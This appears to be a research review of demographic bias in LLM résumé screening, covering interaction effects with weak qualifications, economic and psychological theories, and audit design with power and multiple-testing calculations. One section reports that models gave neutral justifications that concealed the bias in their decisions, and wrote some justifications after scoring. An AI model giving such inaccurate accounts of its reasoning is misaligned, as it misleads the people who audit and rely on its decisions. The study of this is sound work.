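Demographic cues might also matter more when neither candidate is clearly better qualified. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They generated base résumés that met every requirement in real job descriptions. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones to make one candidate in each pair clearly better. For other pairs, they kept the qualifications the same, reworded the text and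 gave the candidates different demographic cues. The models could pick either candidate or decline to choose.

The right answer is to pick the stronger candidate in an unequal pair and to decline to choose in an equal one. The researchers call a candidate "over-assessed" when a model's wrong answer benefits that candidate. If the model declines to choose in an unequal pair, the weaker candidate is over-assessed because it ties with the stronger one.

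One paper reports that over-assessment was similar across groups when paired candidates had unequal qualifications, but not when their qualifications were equal. When equal candidates had explicit demographic cues, such as an award from an association for Black professionals, the models over-assessed White men in 14% of cases and the other groups in 24% on average. This would fit the idea that demographic cues act as a tie-breaker, with little effect unless qualifications are the same.

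The appendix does not support that reading so clearly. The figures for unequal pairs come from names alone, while the 14% and 24% come from explicit cues. With names in both kinds of pair, the comparison is:

| Over-assessment, names only | Unequal pairs | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 46% | 12% |
| Black men | 44% | 11% |
| White women | 42% | 11% |
| White men | 39% | 10% |

The gap between Black women and White men is 7 percentage points in unequal pairs and only 2 in equal ones, but the ratio between the two groups is about 1.2 in both. So there is an interaction in percentage points, in the opposite direction from the reported one, and practically none in ratios. The explicit cue made demographic differences larger among equal candidates, but Castleman and colleagues do not give separate figures for explicit cues in unequal pairs.

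The 7-point gap is not very reliable either. There were 1,159 unequal pairs with different demographics, so each group was probably the weaker candidate in about 290 of them. If the nine models tend to make the same mistakes, a gap of 7 points could arise by chance. The over-assessment rates of 39% to 46% in these pairs are also surprisingly high, because the models picked the better candidate in about 85% of unequal pairs overall, which would imply a rate near 15%. Either different names nearly tripled the error rate or the researchers calculated the two figures differently.

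The experiment measures how close two candidates are, not how weak they are. The candidates in the equal pairs met all the requirements. Two excellent candidates can be as hard to separate as two poor ones, and a model that breaks ties by gender would do so in both cases.

The results for individual models show how a weak preference can decide a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model from the Malt experiment, declined to choose in about half of the equal pairs of nurse practitioners. When it did choose between a man and a woman, it picked the woman nearly twice as often (31% of all such pairs against 17%). Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 98% of the same pairs, so it could rarely favour anyone. Employers may therefore reduce bias more by letting a model answer "no difference" than by searching for an unbiased model, provided that the model uses the option.

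### Unstable scores with no consistent loser

A weak application might also make a model's response to names more erratic without making it worse for any one group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied this with summaries instead of scores. They had four models summarise 1,073 synthetic résumés for matching job advertisements, changing only the name, and collected nearly a million summaries. Each had three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how well the candidate suited the job.

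The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes did. For the same applicant to a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff", a capacity, when the name was an Asian woman's, and of "staff management", an accomplishment, when it was a Black man's. The researchers scored each sentence for this kind of difference and counted a change as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes that occurred when they ran the same name again.

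The researchers tested two measures of wording in each of four models, and in six of the eight cases, large changes were less likely when the résumé matched the job better. The odds ratios ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, where a value below 1 means fewer large changes. Longer résumés also made large changes less likely in seven of the eight cases. These results suggest that names have more influence when a model has less relevant information to work with.

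Candidates with more past jobs had a higher risk in all eight cases, with odds ratios from 1.17 to 1.58, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a thin record made names matter more. The researchers kept only advertisements that scored at least 6 out of 10 for relevance, so the experiment compared adequate matches with good ones and did not test poor ones.

Nghiem and colleagues then had two models rate each candidate's fit from 1 to 10. Some racial groups scored consistently higher than others when the models rated candidates from the full résumé. When the models used only the fourth sentence of a summary, these group differences became negligible, but each candidate's score varied more between names. The share of candidates whose score moved by at least two points between names rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 8.1% to 20.6% with Gemma.

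In such a case, λ in the earlier equation would be about zero for every group, because no group loses on average. Some individual candidates still lose. With a cutoff of 6, changing the name changed the outcome in 8.8% of comparisons when GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, and in 10.2% when Gemma did.

Much of this instability has little to do with names. Between 72% and 88% of the applications with large changes between names also had large changes when the researchers reran the same name. These seem to be borderline cases where any small disturbance, including a new name, can change the wording.

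The isolated score gaps that Roy and colleagues found between Indian surnames look much the same. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave two surgeons named Rahul Damor and Rahul Tiwari 72 each on the full résumé. On a weakened version, it gave Damor, whose surname is from the protected group, 30 and Tiwari 70. Since other pairs moved in the opposite direction, this looks more like instability than a penalty on one group. An employer could reduce instability by averaging several scores for each application or by sending erratic cases to a person, but averaging would not remove a consistent penalty.

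### The results side by side

Each row below shows how the penalty changes as the signal gets weaker, so the Chinese results appear as smaller penalties. The sizes are not comparable across studies because some are log odds from a forced choice and others are percentages or odds ratios.

| Study | Group | Weak signal | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Women | No work experience | Smaller advantage | +0.136 to +0.096 log odds |
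| Wang and colleagues | Black candidates | No work experience | No clear change | +0.094 to +0.075 log odds |
| Wang and colleagues | Disabled candidates | No work experience | Larger penalty | −0.072 to −0.121 log odds |
| Wang and colleagues | Women | General skills one standard deviation below average | Advantage disappears | +0.119 to about −0.01 log odds |
| Wang and colleagues | Black candidates | General skills one standard deviation below average | Advantage becomes a small penalty | +0.079 to about −0.04 log odds |
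| Wang and colleagues | Disabled candidates | General skills one standard deviation below average | Larger penalty | −0.066 to about −0.20 log odds |
| *Minimal But Conditional* | Race and gender groups | Deliberately weakened candidates | Little or no change | Bias stays "very small" |
| *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice* | Women | Ordinary rather than high grades | Smaller penalty | Interaction of 0.113 |
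| *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice* | Women | Ordinary rather than elite university | Smaller penalty | Interaction of 0.066 |
| Castleman and colleagues | Black women compared with White men, names only | No difference in qualifications to decide the choice | Smaller gap in points, similar ratio | 7 points to 2 points |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Eight race and gender groups | Poorer match with the job | Usually more instability, no consistent loser | Odds ratios of 0.78 to 1.06 for a better match |
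| Roy and colleagues | Protected-group Indian surnames | Missing qualifications | No significant group difference | Single pairs up to 40 points apart |

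## Why a model might read the same weak signal differently

Missing work experience increased the penalty for disabled candidates in the US experiment, while ordinary grades reduced the penalty for women in the Chinese one. A useful explanation therefore has to predict where a penalty will appear. Researchers have proposed that human employers show similar patterns because they use group membership to fill gaps in what they know, discriminate mainly when the right decision is unclear, or read the same credential differently for different groups. A language model may also have learned associations from its training text that post-training only partly changed.

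### Guessing from the group average

Statistical discrimination means using group membership to guess at qualities that the evaluator cannot observe. The economist Edmund Phelps proposed a short mathematical version in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, worked out its consequences. An employer wants to know a candidate's ability but sees only a signal, such as a test score, that measures ability with some random error. The best guess is a weighted average:

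expected ability = (1 − γ)·group mean + γ·signal

The weight γ is the reliability of the signal, or the share of its variation that comes from real differences in ability:

γ = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of error)

γ ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. The employer relies more on the group mean as the signal becomes less reliable.

Suppose first that the signal is equally reliable for two groups (γ = 0.6) but the employer believes that group A averages 70 and group B averages 65. A candidate from A with a signal of 50 has an expected ability of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58. For a candidate from B with the same signal, it is 56. Now suppose instead that both groups average 70 but the signal is more reliable for A (γ = 0.8) than for B (γ = 0.5).

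| Expected ability | Signal of 50 | Signal of 70 | Signal of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different means: group A | 58 | 70 | 82 |
| Different means: group B | 56 | 68 | 80 |
| Gap, B minus A | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Different reliability: group A | 54 | 70 | 86 |
| Different reliability: group B | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Gap, B minus A | +6 | 0 | −6 |

When only the means differ, group B loses 2 points at every level of the signal, so there is no interaction in points and the penalty is no larger for weak candidates. Most people probably have this version in mind when they talk about stereotypes.

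When only the reliability differs, the employer rates everyone in group B closer to the average. That hurts strong candidates from B and helps weak ones. Aigner and Cain thought this version more realistic for Black and White workers in the United States, partly because the SAT, a college admissions test, predicted college grades less accurately for Black students.

Phelps assumed the opposite, that ability varied more among Black workers and the signal was therefore more reliable for them. Swapping the two reliabilities in the example reverses the gaps to −6 for a signal of 50 and +6 for a signal of 90. When groups are equally able, statistical discrimination can therefore produce a penalty concentrated among weak candidates only if the evaluator treats the signal as more reliable for the penalised group. The steeper rewards for general skills that Wang and colleagues found for women, Black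 candidates and disabled candidates would fit this version. But it is hard to see why a model would treat the same bullet points as more informative for all three groups.

Employers may also dislike uncertainty. Aigner and Cain therefore subtract an amount that grows with the doubt that remains after the employer sees the signal. If the deduction is 2 points for group A and 5 for group B, the gaps in the second example become +3, −3 and −9. Average candidates from B now also score lower than their counterparts from A, but the weakest still score higher. Aigner and Cain said they knew of no data in which the disadvantaged group did better at the low end, and they doubted that dislike of risk could explain gaps as large as those in real wages.

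A high cutoff can make that advantage irrelevant, because weak candidates from B score higher than their counterparts in A but both fall well below it. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the employer interviews everyone with an expected ability of at least 80. With the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, about 13.2% of group A and 7.9% of group B get an interview. The impact ratio is 0.60, even though the groups are equally able and the employer has made the best available guess about every candidate.

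### When there is no signal at all

When a signal is missing rather than poor, γ is zero and the employer uses only the group mean. In the example with means of 70 and 65, this widens group B's gap by 3 points, from −2 to −5. If the means are equal, there is no gap, even if the signal would have been more reliable for one group than the other.

The same group could therefore gain from a weak signal and lose from a missing one. The Malt estimates fit this pattern, since Gemini penalised Arabic-named men more when they had no projects but less when they had only one year of experience. This could happen if the model assumed a slightly lower average for them and treated their experience as less reliable evidence. But it also penalised inexperienced women and bachelor's-level candidates less, so the match may be a coincidence.

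An empty record may itself be informative. A freelancer with no completed projects might have joined last week, or might have spent two years on the platform without any client choosing them. In the second case, the empty record is evidence against the freelancer. Researchers could separate the two cases by stating the joining date in the profile. If a model falls back on a group average when it lacks information, names should matter most for the freelancer who has just joined.

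The results for missing work experience only partly fit the theory. The penalty for disabled candidates could have grown because the model fell back on a lower assumed average for them. But if women's advantage came from a higher assumed average, it should also have grown when experience was missing, and it shrank.

Aigner and Cain also assume that employers are right about group averages, because competition would drive out those who were persistently wrong. A language model scoring résumés is not under that competitive pressure. Any group average it relies on comes from its training, and it doesn't normally learn how the people it rejected would have performed. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate, and a correspondence experiment can't settle this because invented candidates never do the job. Even accurate inferences would not make the practice lawful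 or fair. Aigner and Cain note that legal definitions of discrimination need not follow economic ones.

### Adding and removing information

If a model uses gender to guess what a résumé leaves out, a fuller résumé should reduce the gender gap. If it prefers one gender, the gap should stay the same. Economists call such a preference taste-based discrimination, after Gary Becker's theory that some employers dislike dealing with certain groups. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) based a test on these two predictions.

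They took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction and made three versions of each, marked "Gender: Male", "Gender: Female" or left neutral. They then created shorter résumés by keeping a random 10%, 40% or 60% of the content. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé from 1 (best) to 3. Finally, they estimated

gap = α + β·log(number of words)

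where the gap is the man's rank minus the woman's, so a positive number means that the model ranked the woman higher. A β of zero means that the gap does not depend on length.

All ten models ranked women higher on average, although the difference was not always significant. In eight of them, the gap did not change significantly with résumé length, which the researchers took as a sign of taste-based bias. The exceptions were Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. With natural logarithms, the estimates for Claude 3 Sonnet imply that women's lead grows from about 0.12 rank places on a 700-word résumé to 0.27 on a 70-word one, while for Llama 3 8B a lead of 0.09 disappears over the same range.

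The researchers also describe Llama 3 8B as having a taste-based bias against women, because its α is −0.165. But α is the predicted gap for a one-word résumé, where the logarithm is zero, so it can't isolate a preference that stays the same at every length.

The eight null results are weaker evidence of taste-based discrimination than they appear. The researchers tested many hypotheses and therefore required a p-value below 0.0005, so a fairly clear trend could still count as no trend. A constant gap is also compatible with statistical discrimination. If a model uses gender to guess something that isn't in the résumé, such as how long the person will stay, more text about past jobs won't replace the guess.

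The test showed that GPT-4o's response to whether a candidate lived close to work, or had a job last year, clearly depended on résumé length. Because the test could detect this kind of effect, it is more believable that the model's response to gender did not depend on length, at least in this 2024 version.

Random cuts remove information about a candidate without making the candidate worse, so the experiment is closer to a test of missing signals than of weak ones. A sharper test would keep the signal fixed and vary its reliability. For example, researchers could give every candidate a score of 60 and describe it as the result of either a long supervised exam or a five-question online quiz. Statistical discrimination based on different group means predicts a larger gap for the quiz, because a less reliable score gives the model more reason to rely on the group mean. A simple preference for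 one group would produce the same gap in both cases.

### Bias where the decision is unclear

Psychologists have a different account, in which bias depends on how much a case leaves to judgement. Dovidio and Gaertner (2000), in *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*, studied people who believe in equality but have negative feelings about Black people that they may not recognise. They expected such people to avoid discriminating when it would be obvious, but to discriminate when they could attribute the decision to something else.

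In 1988–89 and 1998–99, the researchers asked 194 White students at a US college to assess a candidate for a peer counselling programme. Each student read interview excerpts from one candidate, whose list of activities revealed his race. One question was what he would do if a student came to him because she was pregnant. The strong candidate would explain her options and offer the health centre's number, the ambiguous one would offer only the number, and the weak one would tell her the matter was too personal and she must talk to her parents.

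| Share of students recommending the candidate | Black candidate | White candidate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong qualifications | 91% | 85% | +6 |
| Ambiguous qualifications | 45% | 76% | −31 |
| Weak qualifications | 13% | 6% | +7 |

Only the gap in the middle row was statistically significant. Its size is uncertain because each cell had about 32 students, but the pattern was similar in both periods, even though the students' self-reported prejudice had fallen. On a yes-or-no measure, a constant penalty could produce a large gap among ambiguous candidates if they were close to the pass mark. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because a gap also appeared when students rated the strength of their recommendations from 1 to 10. Ambiguous Black candidates scored 4.82 and ambiguous White candidates 5.91, with no significant racial difference for strong or weak candidates.

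A researcher who compared only strong and weak candidates would have found a slight preference for Black candidates at both ends and missed the 31-point gap among candidates in the middle. This pattern also distinguishes the theory from statistical discrimination. In the statistical discrimination formula for expected ability, the gap between groups changes linearly with the signal, so it cannot be large in the middle and close to zero at both ends.

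Post-training might affect a language model much as protecting a self-image affects a person, if it teaches the model to avoid answers that look discriminatory. Demographic cues could then matter most when either answer looks reasonable. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. In its tests, models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided whom to interview, always with an instruction against bias. Plain prompts produced very little bias. When the prompts included details such as a company's name and culture, and in some cases an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points.

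A stricter standard presumably turns some clear acceptances into borderline cases, which fits the theory. But the models consistently favoured Black and female candidates, the reverse of the students' bias. The company details could also have affected the models in ways unrelated to ambiguity. Since the models answered yes or no, a small constant preference would have changed more answers once more candidates were near the cutoff.

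The pairs that Castleman and colleagues used come closer to a direct test. But when names were the only cue, the gap in points was smaller for equally qualified candidates, where the choice should have been least clear. A better experiment would have independent human raters judge how debatable each case is, then have a model score candidates at five or more levels of quality. If ambiguity drives the bias, the gap in scores should be largest for the debatable cases and smaller for clearly weak and clearly strong candidates.

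### Credentials that count for less

People may also reward the same achievement differently depending on who holds it. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés of higher and lower quality. The better ones tended to have more experience, fewer gaps in employment and extra skills or honours.

| Callback rate | Lower quality | Higher quality | Gain from quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
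| White-sounding names | 8.50% | 10.79% | +2.29 |
| Black-sounding names | 6.19% | 6.70% | +0.51 |
| Gap, Black minus White (points) | −2.31 | −4.09 | −1.78 |

Employers penalised Black-sounding names at both levels of résumé quality, and the penalty was larger for the stronger résumés. When the researchers sorted résumés by how likely their contents were to earn a callback, the callback gap was 1.81 percentage points in the lower half and 5.00 in the upper half.

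The interaction is less certain than the average gap. The increase in callbacks from better résumés was almost significant for White-sounding names and not significant for Black-sounding ones, but this does not show that the two increases differ. The difference between them is 1.78 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 1.6 based on the published rates and sample sizes. With the other way of sorting résumés, the difference is 3.19 points, with a standard error of about 2.0. Both differences could be due to chance.

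If the interaction effects are real, one possible explanation is that the model treats Black applicants' professional signals as less reliable, while something else lowers their scores throughout. Bertrand and Mullainathan were sceptical of the reliability explanation for employers because both groups listed the same credentials, many of which employers could easily verify. They suggested that some employers might instead stop reading when they saw a Black-sounding name. A language model processes the entire résumé, but it could still give little weight to the text after the name.

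Quadlin's *The mark of a woman's record* (2018) found an even sharper pattern among new graduates. Quadlin submitted 2,106 applications that varied in gender, grades and college subject. Callback rates for men and women did not differ significantly overall. Grades mattered little for men, while women benefited from moderate grades but not from high ones. Among applicants with top grades, employers called men back nearly twice as often as women. According to Ohio State University's *High GPA could work against young women job hunters* (2018), the ratio was three to one for mathematics graduates in this group, but business and English graduates showed no such gap.

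Callbacks for women fell at the highest grades, which less reliable signals can't explain. If employers distrusted women's grades, better grades would help women less, but they would never lower expected ability. Quadlin then surveyed 261 hiring managers and found that they valued competence and commitment in men but likability in women, a trait they associated with moderate grades. High grades seem to have made employers see a woman as more able but less likable.

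In these experiments, strong candidates face the larger penalty. The Chinese job-advertisement study found the same pattern in language models, but it does not show whether the models made a similar inference about personality. To test that, researchers could add a former supervisor's comment that the candidate is warm and easy to work with. If the models penalise high-achieving women because they infer that these women are less likable, the comment should narrow the gap among candidates with top grades and do little for those with ordinary grades. If the models instead treat women's grades as less reliable, an independently verified exam result should narrow the gap more than the comment does.

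### What training leaves behind

These theories describe how an evaluator behaves, but a language model's training history might explain where the behaviour came from. During pretraining, the model can learn associations from its text, such as which groups tend to appear alongside which jobs. Post-training can then change those associations.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares language models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, with human answers to the same US labour-market survey, which varied education, gender and occupation. Llama 8B gave a college degree almost no weight before tuning (a coefficient of 0.03) but more weight than people did afterwards (1.82, compared with 1.09). Its coefficient for being a man rather than a woman went from an insignificant 0.03 to −0.13, compared with 0.02 for people. Tuning shifted the gender effect towards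 women in four of the five models tested both before and after it, and left the effect practically unchanged in the fifth.

The two Qwen models in these pairs already gave a degree substantial weight and slightly favoured women before tuning, so such preferences do not always originate in post-training. Because these results are average effects, they show that post-training can change both the weight of a credential and the effect of gender, but they do not show whether it makes a degree count more for one gender.

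Post-training may also correct a model's response to some cues and not others. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports tests of 19 models on texts in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and in standard American English. All 19 rated the dialect writers as less educated and less hireable, with the difference in hireability significant for 14 of them. There was no such uniform penalty when names conveyed race.

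One possible reason is that developers have trained models to be careful with names and explicit labels but have paid less attention to dialect. The experiment did not compare models before and after post-training, so this remains a guess. If so, a sparse application could be risky for dialect speakers because it leaves the model with little to judge apart from their writing. An experiment could test this by varying dialect and work experience together, before and after post-training.

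Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Karvonen and Marks recorded this activity as a model processed descriptions of people from different groups, and used the differences between the group averages to find one direction for race and another for gender. While the model assessed a candidate, they moved its internal state to the midpoint along each direction. This reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only racial cue was membership in a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black.

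The same method could show whether a larger penalty for newcomers depends on the model's internal representation of race or gender. If the interaction remained after the edit, researchers would have to look at other information in a name, such as social class. If it disappeared, they would still not know whether the model had relied on a group average or used race or gender to break a tie, because both processes could use the same representation.

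### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it gave a low score may not reveal demographic bias. Karvonen and Marks had models reason briefly before each yes-or-no decision, and the models justified their decisions in neutral terms, with no sign of the demographic bias in the results.

Each of those reasons, such as limited experience, may be true of the rejected candidate. The bias can be detected only by checking whether the same weakness leads to rejection more often in one group, and a justification for a single candidate doesn't include that comparison. A justification also can't have caused the score if the model wrote it afterward, as Gemini did at Malt.

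Asking for more detailed ratings might not help. The students in Dovidio and Gaertner's experiment rated Black and White candidates as equally qualified but were much less likely to recommend the Black candidate when the qualifications were ambiguous. The bias affected how they used the qualifications, so it did not show up in their ratings.

A stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. Suppose a model's explanations for giving Arabic-named newcomers low scores often include a lack of client references. Researchers could add identical references to the profiles of Arabic-named and European-named newcomers and score them again. If the gap closes, the missing references were probably part of the cause. If both scores rise by the same amount, the references affected the scores but do not explain the gap.

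## How to test for interactions in an audit

A model's stated reasons may not reveal an interaction, but an auditor who controls the applications can measure one directly. An interaction-aware audit estimates conditional gaps as well as the average gap. It works like an ordinary correspondence experiment, except that the auditor varies the candidates' strength as well as their names. The main difficulty is that the effects can be tiny. At Malt, the largest published interactions with a name were about 0.07 points on a 10-point scale.

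### Groups, signals and profiles

Before scoring anything, the auditor should write down which groups, professional signals and job the audit will cover. These should reflect the employer's real applicants. For example, the auditor would test missing reputation for a freelance platform with many newcomers, and short work histories for a graduate employer. Two group comparisons and three signals, with a strong and a weak level of each signal, give six interactions, which is few enough to test properly. The plan should also state the smallest interaction that would matter, because that determines how many profiles the audit needs.

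Each base profile should then appear at several levels of the signal, with everything else unchanged. For reputation, the levels might be five completed projects, one project, no projects after a week on the platform, no projects after two years, and no information about reputation. Missing information needs its own level because a model may treat it differently from negative information.

Résumés at every level of strength should be for the same job. Kevin Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* used a strong résumé for a finance job, a decent one for a human resources job and a weak one for a fraud-prevention job. If a model's gender gap differed between the strong and weak résumés, the cause could be the job rather than the candidate's strength. His check on the résumés is still worth copying. Three experienced recruiters scored them without knowing the models' answers, and all three ranked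 them in the intended order, with average scores of 76, 55 and 33.

Profiles also need scores that can move in both directions. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave each of their 100 base résumés a minor weakness, such as a missing secondary skill, so that scores could rise as well as fall. The weakest profiles should likewise score well above the bottom of the scale so that their scores can fall.

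### Names and other cues

Each group needs many names, because a model may respond to a particular name rather than to the group it suggests. Roy and colleagues compiled 40 male and 40 female first names for each of five racial and ethnic groups. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group and put each on at most 12 résumés.

Suppose that the extra penalty for a weak signal varies between names within a group, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With K names in each group, this variation alone gives the estimated interaction a standard error of

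√(2 × 0.1² / K)

With three names per group, the standard error is 0.08 points, which is larger than the 0.07-point effect the auditor is looking for. Adding résumés without adding names would not reduce this error, but using 32 names per group would reduce it to 0.025 points. Each name should also appear at every level of the signal, so that a model's tendency to score some names higher overall cancels out of the interaction estimate.

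The names should come from population records. When Roy and colleagues asked models to invent names for people in various occupations, the models rarely gave orthopaedic surgeons female names but usually gave them to obstetricians. An auditor who let a model invent the candidates for each job would build the same associations into the test.

It also helps to ask the model which group each candidate seems to belong to. Keita and colleagues found that four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions of a résumé at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. When the models didn't recognise the group, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A gap between Hispanic and White candidates in that experiment could therefore partly reflect how clearly the résumés signalled each group.

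Adding a second kind of demographic cue to an audit may be more useful than adding a second list of names. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice and signalled the user's race in several ways. Three lists of names changed the answers in almost the same way, with an average correlation of about 0.99. The effects of African American dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other cues. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue. The study did not test hiring decisions, but its results suggest that findings for names may not apply to dialect or club memberships.

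### Repeated runs and a positive control

The auditor should score each profile several times and mix the groups and signal levels within every run, because a model's scores can drift between runs. Webster scored the same résumés in three successive runs, and in 13 of 39 combinations of model and résumé the scores changed significantly between runs, by as much as 9 points out of 100. If the auditor had scored one group on Monday and the other on Friday, this drift would have looked like bias. Keita and colleagues had to generate some of their results in later runs, which produced the two largest gender gaps for Llama in the role of a senior HR expert.

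Weak profiles may need more runs than strong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for Webster's unnamed finance résumé had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 9.8 for the underqualified fraud résumé. With variation like that, nearly all the random error in the interaction estimate comes from the weak profile, so most of the extra runs should go to it.

The audit also needs a positive control to detect models that ignore qualifications. Grok 3 gave 92 to all three of Webster's unnamed résumés, even though the recruiters' scores were more than 40 points apart. Adding names to the finance and human resources résumés changed nothing. Webster then wrote a restaurant worker's résumé for a finance director's job and filled it with financial jargon, including mentions of overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 also gave this résumé 92, but gave a similar one without the jargon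 15. GPT-4o gave both 10.

Tests like these cover only large differences in quality. To check whether the analysis can detect small effects, the auditor can add a known interaction to the scores. If scores are whole numbers, lowering a random 7% of group B's weak-signal scores by one point adds an interaction of −0.07. The auditor can repeat this many times and count how often the analysis detects the change.

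### How many profiles it takes

Suppose the auditor scores N different profiles, with a quarter in each combination of group (A or B) and signal level (strong or weak). If scores within each combination have a standard deviation of σ, then

standard error of the average gap = 2σ / √N

standard error of the interaction = 4σ / √N

The estimate of the interaction is less precise than the estimate of the average gap because the interaction is the difference between two gaps, each estimated from half of the data. Its standard error is twice as large, and halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many profiles as detecting an average gap of the same size. Detecting an interaction half as large as the average gap takes sixteen times as many.

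For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Scores in the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so detecting an interaction of 0.07 points takes

N = (2.8 × 4 × 1.3 / 0.07)² ≈ 43,300

Matching greatly reduces this number. The auditor scores each profile once with a name from each group and analyses the difference between the two scores, which removes everything the two versions have in common. If there are P pairs, half strong and half weak, and the differences have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the interaction is 2s / √P.

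The value of s depends on how often changing the name changes the score. If the score moves up or down by one point in 10% of pairs and stays the same in the rest, s is about √0.1, or 0.32.

| Design | Scores needed to detect an average gap of 0.07 | Scores needed to detect an interaction of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Different profiles in each group | 10,800 | 43,300 |
| Different profiles, adjusted for professional signals | 1,100 | 4,300 |
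| Matched pairs, name changes the score in 25% of pairs | 800 | 3,200 |
| Matched pairs, name changes the score in 10% of pairs | 320 | 1,280 |

The adjustment in the second row works well only because a simple sum of professional signals explained 90% of the variation in Malt's scores. Matching would have a bigger advantage with real résumés, which contain a lot of free text that a regression can't capture. All of these figures assume the auditor uses enough names.

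The auditor should include far more weak candidates than the employer normally sees. If only 5% of the profiles are weak, the unmatched design needs about 228,000 scores instead of 43,300.

A small pilot can estimate s for a particular model. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, DeepSeek and Llama had similar gender gaps when acting as an ordinary recruiter ($1,924 and $2,082), but the difference between the male and female versions of a résumé varied about twice as much for Llama. Detecting a gap of a given size would therefore take about four times as many résumés with Llama.

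### Reporting the gaps

With matched pairs, the auditor subtracts group A's score from group B's for every profile and averages the differences at each signal level. The interaction λ is the average at the weak level minus the average at the strong level. The results below are invented for an audit with 800 pairs at each level and an employer who shortlists everyone scoring at least 7. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

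| B minus A | Strong signal | Weak signal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean score | −0.01 (−0.03 to +0.01) | −0.09 (−0.12 to −0.06) | −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) |
| Pairs in which only A passes | 12 | 60 | |
| Pairs in which only B passes | 10 | 28 | |
| Gap in pass rate, percentage points | −0.3 (−1.4 to +0.9) | −4.0 (−6.3 to −1.7) | −3.8 (−6.3 to −1.2) |

The report should include the gap at every level as well as λ, both in points and in pass rates at the employer's real cutoff, because the two scales can give different results.

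A strict cutoff can turn small differences in score into large differences in outcome. Tan and colleagues made 40 versions of each base résumé, with the same qualifications but different languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies. If a model had ignored these details, every version would have tied for the top score. When the models weren't asked for an explanation, each demographic group's résumés reached the top score only about 30% of the time on average across 18 models.

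An interaction may exist even if the test for it is not statistically significant. If the confidence interval runs from −0.10 to +0.06, the data are compatible with no interaction but also with one larger than any reported for names at Malt. The auditor can rule out a meaningful interaction only if the whole interval is closer to zero than the threshold in the original plan.

### Many tests and false alarms

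Webster tested 13 versions of eight AI platforms on three résumés for interactions between race and gender, for a total of up to 39 tests. He labelled these tests exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Five had p-values below 0.05 (from 0.023 to 0.048), while chance alone would produce about two.

Two of the five significant results cannot be right, because they are for Grok 3 on résumés where Webster's other tables show the same score for every named candidate, leaving no difference for race or gender to explain. That leaves three significant results in 37 tests, and chance would produce at least that many about 28% of the time if the tests were independent. Each result is also based on only about a dozen ratings for each combination of race and gender. None of the five has a p-value below about 0.0013, the threshold after correcting for 39 tests.

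Webster was stricter in his main analysis, which compared each combination of race and gender with a résumé that had no name. He used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so he required a p-value below 0.0028 for the 18 comparisons within each model. But across all 13 models there were 234 comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would still be almost 50%.

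Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each of the two recruiter roles, enough to produce about 28 false alarms per role at the 5% level. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which suits a broad search because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The Bonferroni correction is a better choice for a handful of planned tests that could lead an employer to abandon a model. With six planned interactions, it requires roughly 50% more profiles than uncorrected tests would.

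The problem gets worse when an auditor searches for the worst-treated subgroup. In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues described "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model passes a fairness test on each attribute separately but fails on a combination. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a model accepts all the Black men and White women but rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender. A model could also accept men and women at equal rates, and newcomers and veterans at equal rates, while rejecting every female newcomer.

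Checking every combination would catch such a case, but the number of combinations grows quickly as signals are added. Malt's three levels of experience, three of skills and five of reputation give 96 sets of candidates, including sets defined without one or more of these signals. Comparing Arabic-named and European-named men in every set would produce about five false alarms at the 5% level, even if names had no effect on the model's scores.

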